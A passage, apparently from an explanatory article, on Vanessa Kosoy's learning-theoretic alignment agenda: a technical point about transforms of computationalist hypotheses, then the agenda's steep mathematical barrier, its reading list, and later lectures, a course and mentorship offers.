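- The transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis, and dropping α from the result gives back the agent's original beliefs about r.

Suppose the agent becomes certain that r outputs 0. By the first two properties, α must still be {0, 1}. But a computationalist hypothesis that allows r to output 0 with this α must also allow it to output 1, which contradicts the agent's belief. The liberal transform lacks the first property and the conservative transform lacks the second. Choosing axioms would therefore require deciding which property matters more, and the answer may depend on what agents need in order to learn.

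### A wall of mathematics

Several readers of the 2021 article said the mathematics made it hard to follow. One was interested in the problem but complained that newcomers face many formulas without the simple examples that make ordinary Bayesianism intuitive. Another forgot what the symbols meant soon after reading their definitions. Kosoy told the first reader that Appel was working on a textbook. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she acknowledges that the agenda's mostly technical output leaves people confused about its purpose.

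The work requires a lot of background. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* recommends eight textbooks on mathematics and theoretical computer science and seven on AI theory, often only selected chapters, followed by research papers on reinforcement learning. Kosoy argues that many of the agenda's open questions are ready for more researchers to work on in parallel, but few people can take them up or check the existing proofs without long preparation.

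More teaching material is now available. In October 2024, Kosoy released video lectures on the agenda, recorded for participants in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. A recorded course on statistical learning theory followed in October 2025, with lecture notes and homework. The course covers background needed to prove regret bounds, but not physicalism itself. Ogren and Kosoy's 2025 article introduces physicalism informally and doesn't require readers to know the original.

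In February 2025, Kosoy also asked who would be interested in a mentorship programme for the agenda. In January 2026, she invited applications to work with her through PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships in AI safety.
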